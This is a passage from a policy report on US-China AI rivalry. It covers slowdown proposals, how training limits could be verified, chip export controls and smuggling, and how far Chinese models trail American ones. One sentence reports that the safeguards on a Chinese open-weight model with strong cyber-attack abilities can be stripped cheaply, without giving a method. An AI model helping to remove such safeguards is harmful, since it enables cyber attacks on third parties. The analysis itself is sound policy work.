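China is also much friendlier to international bodies than the United States is. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi, who has repeatedly said that AI must develop under human control, most recently in Shenzhen, with Trump, who has dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's statements commit China to very little, but a Chinese negotiator could build on them, whereas an American one would have to contradict the president.

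Chinese state media present the US dispute over slowing AI development as a sham. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Global Times, quotes experts who argue that both camps want to contain China. In their view, US officials want to keep their technological supremacy by going faster, while US companies want to keep it by persuading everyone else to stop. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down and said that each wanted only its rivals to do so.

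The accusation that Amodei's plan is meant to contain China has some basis. The plan includes tighter chip controls, and to Beijing it looks like an offer to slow down only as much as the US can without letting China catch up. But Amodei can still be right about the danger even if his plan serves American interests. Ma's prediction has also proved slightly wrong, since Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run, though it has continued the rest of its research.

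Whether Beijing's refusal would last is harder to judge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the refusal partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. He argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the position may well change as Chinese companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is conjecture, and it depends on Chinese labs looking for that evidence and reporting it to their government.

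### What a verifiable agreement would need

Neither government would slow down on the other's word alone. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Still, researchers have worked out in some detail what an agreement would involve.

**Deciding what to limit.** The simplest thing to limit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Inspectors can measure compute without judging how dangerous a model is. But as training methods improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had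 halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same performance two years later with one-eighth of the compute.

Which country gains also depends on the type of limit. If both countries froze their stock of chips, the United States would keep its larger stock. If both accepted the same cap on model capabilities, American companies would reach it first and Chinese companies would catch up. Equal waiting periods would keep the gap at about the same number of months. Each government can therefore favor a version of a fair slowdown that benefits it, and the two would have to agree on one before inspections could begin.

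**Finding the data centres.** A large training run is difficult to hide because of the electricity it needs. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips*

and about 45 megawatts of power, including cooling. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment that such a site requires. Newer chips do the same work with less power, however, and a developer could spread the run over several smaller sites.

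A lower limit would require monitoring smaller sites. Scher and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the same efficiency, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit. But finding every cluster of that size would require searching ordinary offices and server rooms, which satellites cannot do.

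A photograph does not show how many chips a building contains. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore suggests monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips. This is feasible for new chips because few factories can make the most advanced ones. It is harder for chips that are already in use, smuggled or made in China. To track the chips it makes, China would have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, which are among its most closely guarded industrial sites.

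Shavit's proposal would let inspectors verify a training run without receiving a copy of the model. Software built into the training chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about the training to prove how those weights were produced, and inspectors would check that the proof matched the snapshot and that the run had followed the rules. They could do part of this by rerunning sections of the training on a computer both sides trusted.

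Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1 percent of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors checked 300 at random, the chance of finding none of the chips used in the run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This assumes that the chips' records are accurate. The register must also be complete, because sampling registered chips would not detect a run in a secret data centre.

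*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to evade several of these at once. The paper concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

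All this works best for a limit on training, but Amodei most wants a waiting period that would restrict what a company does with a finished model. The same chips can run a model for customers or for AI research, and telling the two apart requires knowing the content of the work. Inspectors would have to read logs or work inside the company. METR's evaluators may be able to do that at Anthropic. It is hard to imagine Washington giving Chinese officials the same access, or Beijing admitting Americans to its leading labs, because access that exposes cheating would also help a spy. The difficulty of verification alone may make even Amodei's cautious hopes for a speed limit too optimistic.

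Inspectors have to discover cheating before the country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, gaining that advantage takes less time if both countries keep adding compute during a halt, so an agreement that didn't limit chip purchases would need faster inspections than one that did.

No court could compel either country to comply. The main penalty for a violation would be that the other country resumed development at full speed. Washington could also tighten China's access to chips, and Beijing could restrict rare earths, whose supply the two governments were still discussing in September. Such threats can deter a government that values the agreement, but they are blunt. Unless the two countries agreed on intermediate steps for handling complaints, a dispute over one data centre could end the agreement.

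Much of the machinery for an agreement is missing, and the parts that exist were mostly built for other purposes:

| Part of an agreement | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Compute thresholds in American and European laws | A ceiling or waiting period that binds both countries |
| Finding sites | Satellite images and power records | A duty to declare data centres to the other side |
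| Counting chips | Sales and export licence records | A shared register, with inspection of chip factories |
| Inspection | Outside evaluators at some US companies | Snapshots of weights and monitoring devices on chips |
| Breach | An agreed incident channel with no published procedures | Agreed deadlines, challenge inspections and penalties |

### Why analysts doubt an agreement, and why some do not rule it out

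Other obstacles come before the technical gaps. Leicht and Singer write that an international deal would first require a pacing standard that companies agree on, a way to check that they comply, and a US government that considers pacing desirable. In September, Anton Leicht saw little engagement with Amodei's standard from the rest of the industry and judged Congress unlikely to act in time. On this view, the US government is a greater immediate barrier than China, since it can hardly ask China to accept a limit that it refuses to place on its own companies.

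EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings, a think tank, thinks distrust could hinder even modest cooperation, and the Shenzhen meeting illustrated the problem. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes how the two presidents held hands and hugged briefly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Such pressure may improve the American bargaining position, but it also supports the claim in Chinese state media that Washington's real aim is containment.

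Those who think an agreement is possible generally expect it to start small. Chan suggests starting by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. The Washington summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups it created, which could stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow.

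The Cold War offers some support for this hope. It shows that rivals can set up a warning channel before they agree to limits, and can deepen verification over time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the first SALT agreement in 1972. They remained bitter rivals, but neither had to trust the other, because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Only under a 1987 treaty did they give each other's inspectors extensive access to their sites.

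The Cold War precedent is much less encouraging about timing. The US and the Soviet Union took nine years to get from the hotline to the SALT agreement, whereas Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within six to twelve months. Verification would also be harder, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see which program a data centre is running. The precedent is better evidence that rivals can agree to limits than that the US and China could do so soon enough.

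Officials are right that, for now, China would probably not match an American slowdown, but that is a weaker reason never to ask. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business from Shenzhen is mainly tariffs. They could also agree on which incidents to report, or have engineers from both countries test monitoring devices on a few data centres. Neither step would delay any American model. The employees' July letter asked for this kind of work, and the race with China gives the administration no obvious reason to refuse it.

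## Leadership in computing power

The United States may be only six to twelve months ahead of China in models, but it has about seven times as much compute. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and data centres. Washington tries to widen this gap by building more compute at home and limiting what China can get. The United States might be able to slow its AI research and still stay ahead if the gap were large enough, so the lead in compute matters to both sides of the dispute over a slowdown.

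### From chips to better models

With seven times as many chips, a developer can in principle finish the same training run in a seventh of the time, or train a much larger model in the same time. Developers also need chips to test training methods in many smaller experiments and to run finished models. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank study, estimates that with 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese lab DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly has.

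The chips used to train AI models can also run AI agents. If agents take over AI research, compute will determine how many of them a lab can put to work. A lab with 700,000 chips could run seven times as many agents as a lab with 100,000, assuming the two labs' agents are equally efficient. Compute therefore becomes more valuable as recursive self-improvement gets closer.

Chips also need electricity. China is short of chips, while the United States is short of grid connections and generating equipment. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study of US-Chinese competition by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that Huawei's flagship AI system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Rhodium still expects China to have enough affordable power in 2030 to match the total US capacity. American policy tries to relieve the US shortage while keeping China short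 of chips.

Governments can control chips much more easily than ideas. A researcher can publish a training method or take it to a new employer, and a rival can copy some of a model's abilities from its outputs. An advanced chip has to be made in one of a few factories, usually has to cross a border, and needs power from a grid. Rhodium Group found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres as Huawei and its partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by the think tank CSIS, therefore treats chip export controls as AI policy, with semiconductors as the means.

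Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes this method. It leaves out memory speed and the connections between chips, so it overrates chips that calculate quickly but move data slowly.

More compute has not given the United States a proportionate lead in models. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China's total stock of computing power grew at that rate, China would need about 25 months to reach the present American level, yet its models are only six to twelve months behind.

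Rhodium Group attributes the difference to better algorithms, distillation, evasion of export controls and loopholes in those controls. It also calculates that American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Chinese companies therefore narrowed the gap in models while falling further behind in spending. The US government can act against smuggling and loopholes, and perhaps against distillation, but it cannot stop Chinese researchers from inventing better algorithms.

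### Building more at home

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" for its infrastructure policy. It calls for exempting data centres from the longer forms of environmental review, opening federal land to them and keeping open power plants that would otherwise close early. It also backs new nuclear and geothermal power. On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centre projects with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

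Stargate is the best-known project. Trump announced it at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle on January 21, 2025, the day after he took office. The companies intended to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, beginning in Abilene, Texas. The money is private, and the government contributes mainly permission and encouragement.

It is hard to tell how much of the building boom these policies caused, since American companies were already outspending Chinese ones five to one before any of the policies existed. Rhodium Group expects equipment backlogs, queues for grid connections, and siting and permit procedures to limit new power supply until 2030. Federal permits solve only part of this, because states, local authorities and utilities make many of the decisions, and residents increasingly oppose new data centres.

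Money may also become a limit. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Epoch AI calculated that the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Amodei's plan leaves companies free to add chips, so none of this construction would have to stop. The waiting period by itself would not prevent a company from selling the model either. But the plan could affect construction indirectly, because companies raise money for data centres on the promise of better models, and a law that delayed those models could make investors more cautious. Officials could reasonably use this argument, but it applies much more strongly to a long moratorium than to a 60-day wait.

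### Holding China back

The Biden administration introduced the main chip controls in October 2022. Selling the most advanced AI chips to China then required a licence, which the Commerce Department would refuse by default. The Trump administration at first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, but it allowed sales to resume that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

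In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced its presumption of refusal for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of equal or lower performance, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to US customers. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and exporters must give BIS a list of any intended remote users in China, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think-tank memo, describes the change as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

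Regulators have approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece that favours tighter controls. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as Colossus 2, Elon Musk's giant data centre in Tennessee, had in March 2026. But the approved chips may not all be delivered, and Beijing has tried to reduce its companies' reliance on American chips.

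China can't yet replace those chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

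These forecasts depend heavily on China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip's processor very quickly. Rhodium Group calculates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones, but each chip also needs this memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company control the world market, and US rules forbid sales to China. A Chinese manufacturer, CXMT, aimed to begin mass production of its own version in 2026. If it succeeds, a forecast of 1 percent could be much too low.

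### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies also obtain chips that no regulator has approved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

Estimates of the American lead depend on how many chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal purchases and its own factories. Adding the low estimate for smuggling gives China about 7 percent of the total, and adding the high estimate gives it 14 percent. If the US share is 72 percent, the United States has about five to ten times as much compute as China.

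Customs records support the higher part of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Taiwan records where it sends its servers, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does with China. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal, but the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers.

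An H100 and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of the chips. That number is within Epoch's range, although SemiAnalysis's data extend into 2026 and newer chips do more computation with the same power.

In November, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the best-known case. The US government was already investigating whether it supplied American compute to Chinese customers when press reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a Megaspeed executive suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 note on American technology controls, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it had put off restricting Megaspeed for months although Bessent and others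 pressed it to act. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies on November 23.

Huang testified to Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed the executive was a spy. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Whatever the investigation finds, the reported delay shows that officials who want to win the race with China can disagree about enforcing the controls meant to help.

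### The rule on rented chips

Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export. By August, officials were mapping these rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the loophole.

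The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is meant to close the remote access loophole. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026). That put Scott Bessent's Treasury in charge of a policy that the Commerce Department normally handles.

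Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that California's law uses to define a frontier model. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so a Chinese lab can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a training run between them.

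The rule also applies to existing data centres. Operators that already provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

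The rule had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues write that Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

But the rule leaves several gaps. It requires a licence to export the chips, but BIS has no authority over renting them out, as ChinaTechNews points out. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The chips that run such a system can also train a language model, and an exporter would struggle to tell which use a buyer intends.

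The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not.

### How much time stricter controls could gain

Rhodium Group compares two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

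The figures are ratios of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese expansion | 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy makes a huge difference by 2030 if China's chip industry struggles, but a modest one if it succeeds. However, opponents of strict controls argue that such controls push China to build its own industry faster. If they are right, the choice is between strict controls with fast Chinese expansion and transactional controls with slow expansion. The United States leads by a factor of five in 2030 in both cases, so strict controls would gain it nothing in the long run. They would still give it a much larger lead in 2027, when the AI companies expect the most dangerous systems to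 be close.

A rough calculation suggests that strict controls could offset about half or more of the delay from a 60-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock put at about four months in total. If Chinese compute doubles every nine months, a 12-fold gap puts China about seven months further behind in compute than a 7-fold gap. At present, a 25-month lead in compute translates into a lead of only six to twelve months in models. At that ratio, the extra seven months of compute would become about two to three months of model progress.

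Strict controls could therefore greatly reduce how much of its lead the US would lose during a short waiting period, though it would probably still lose some. They could not offset the loss from the year or two of extra time that Amodei hoped for in September. Strict enforcement is also not likely. Rhodium Group expects a muddled path between the two scenarios, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and rival advisers keep gaining and losing influence with Trump.

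### Whether to sell China chips

People who agree that the United States must win the AI race disagree sharply about selling chips to China. Huang argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on American compute. Sacks made a similar case while in the White House, arguing that Nvidia's sales in China take sales from Huawei and that developers who build on Nvidia's software find it hard to switch.

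Some evidence supports them. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that the controls led Chinese companies to find workarounds and rely less on large quantities of hardware. Rhodium Group reports that sales by China's top five local suppliers of chipmaking equipment have recently grown by 36 percent a year, while the leading foreign suppliers' sales in China have shrunk slightly. It is less clear that selling more chips would reverse this, because China wanted its own semiconductor industry years before the controls of 2022. In December 2025 Sacks himself said that China appeared to be turning the H200 down because it wanted independence, which would limit the leverage the United States could gain by selling it chips.

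Security hawks want to withhold advanced chips from China. David Feith, who worked on technology at Trump's National Security Council in 2025, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" and cites leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, who have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as their major constraint. Anthropic told the government in April 2025 that American dominance in AI depended on keeping the advantage in compute. Amodei's plan relies on the same controls to make pacing feasible. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

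The disagreement stems from different views of recursive self-improvement. Huang sees it as another step in the normal course of AI development, in which case market share over decades matters more than who has the most chips in 2027. Anthropic thinks it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so computing power over the next few years is critical.

Either position is coherent, but the administration combines parts of both. It refuses a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", which fits Anthropic's view of the technology, and it allows H200 sales to China, which fits Huang's. The sales could also reduce the lead that it says a slowdown would endanger. If the 900,000 approved chips were all H200s, they would have added nearly half to China's stock of compute at the end of 2025. That equals about five months of growth at the global rate. If the same chips were added a year later,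 to a larger stock, they would equal a little over two months of growth. Measured only in compute, the effect of the sales on the lead is comparable to that of Gould and Bostock's four-month delay.

The administration's answer is that selling older chips to China earns revenue and influence, whereas a slowdown gives up part of the lead for nothing. In July 2025, when the H20 was at issue, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the strategy as keeping the best chips at home while selling China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. When Trump later approved the H200 sales, he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips and said the deal would protect national security while supporting American jobs and benefiting taxpayers.

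That position is consistent if AI takeover is a fantasy. For anyone who thinks the risk is real, a slowdown allows time for safety work, and the chip sales give that time to China. The answer also requires the United States to be willing to cut off supplies at some point, because otherwise it can't use China's dependence as leverage. The November rule suggests that part of the administration is willing. But the rule did not cancel the H200 licences, so a Chinese company may now need permission to rent the same chips in Malaysia that it already has permission to install in Shanghai.

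## Leadership in models and commercial use

The government values computing power mainly for what American companies do with it. Officials want those companies to build the world's best models and supply most of the world's users, and they fear that a slowdown would endanger both goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, compares countries by investment, performance and adoption, and ranks the United States first on most measures. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones.

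### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers estimate the American lead over China in months indirectly. They give many models the same tasks, place the models on a single scale and look for the older American model that matches the newest Chinese one. The lag is the time between the two release dates.

CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing to evaluate V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and

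*chance that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older.

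GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The gap varies greatly by test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent. CAISI does not publish the PortBench tasks, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

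Some accounts describe the US lead over China as almost gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. But a difference of a few percent can correspond to many months of progress, especially when both models score near a test's maximum.

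CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), suggested a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December and matched one from February in cyber operations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models from early and mid-2025.

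Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

| Measured by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | About 8 months |
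| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber operations | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber operations | 4 to 7 months |

The leads of six to twelve months that Sacks, Sullivan and Amodei have given are therefore reasonable for models in general but too high for cyber operations. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a four-month delay. That would halve an eight-month lead and eliminate a four-month lead.

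Officials sometimes rely on public rankings rather than their own government's tests. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking of coding models. Sacks called this "concerning" and used it to argue against regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

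A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much less impressive results. In 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so 20 times on average. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. These tests covered only cyber operations. Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model as a whole was at least four months behind and probably six.

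### Open-weight competition

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Most leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer or a cloud company.

The size of the American lead is hard to judge. American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so comparing public releases can understate the lead. Open-weight models may also perform better in tests than in practice. Mowshowitz thinks some of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and that it probably does better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so much worse on cyber attacks than on other tasks.

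A lag of a few months matters less when the trailing model is free to download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A government that keeps a dangerous American model off the market may therefore gain only a few months before anyone can download a similar one.

In April, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release because of its cyber abilities. In September, an American developer reported that the latest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete cyber attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. In a joint report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their example implies a lag of about five months,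 only slightly less than six. The more serious problem is that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

The committees also found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had used them for customer assistance, coding projects and inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Nobody knows the full extent, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

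Price is one attraction of Chinese models, although they are not always cheaper. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found that the Chinese model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to work with.

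The committees see a Chinese strategy behind this. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users find it hard to leave. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick used the same word for the American strategy of selling chips to China. But Chinese developers may not keep their prices low. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

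*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, faster frontier development would not fix the problem, since American companies adopted Chinese models while American labs were working at full speed. The committees instead want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight model. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A mandatory slowdown at the frontier would allow both the open-weight model and the bill's measures, as long as the open models stayed below the slowdown's thresholds.

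### Making American AI the world standard

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI as complete packages. Each package includes chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the Commerce Department selects some as priorities. The government can then support those with loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

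The theory is that the first supplier has a lasting advantage. A hospital system that trains its staff on American software, stores its data in an American cloud and runs it on American chips would find it expensive to switch to Huawei and DeepSeek. Other countries would also be more likely to adopt American technical standards.

The programme's ambitions are better documented than its results. In its report, published six months after the order, the Council of Economic Advisers cites mainly promises as evidence of success abroad. The European Union pledged to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and the United Arab Emirates named AI as a main area for $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States. The Emirati pledge came before the order and the European one before the programme had opened, so neither shows that the programme works. The report's section on how the administration is increasing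 adoption discusses only energy policy.

American AI had already spread widely abroad without government help. The Council notes that only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States. According to the House committees, American companies lack an open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance the market demands. An export package with expensive closed models does not provide one.

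In August the White House was also drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese AI frameworks, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Such a demand might win some contracts, but it could make open-weight models more attractive, because no foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers.

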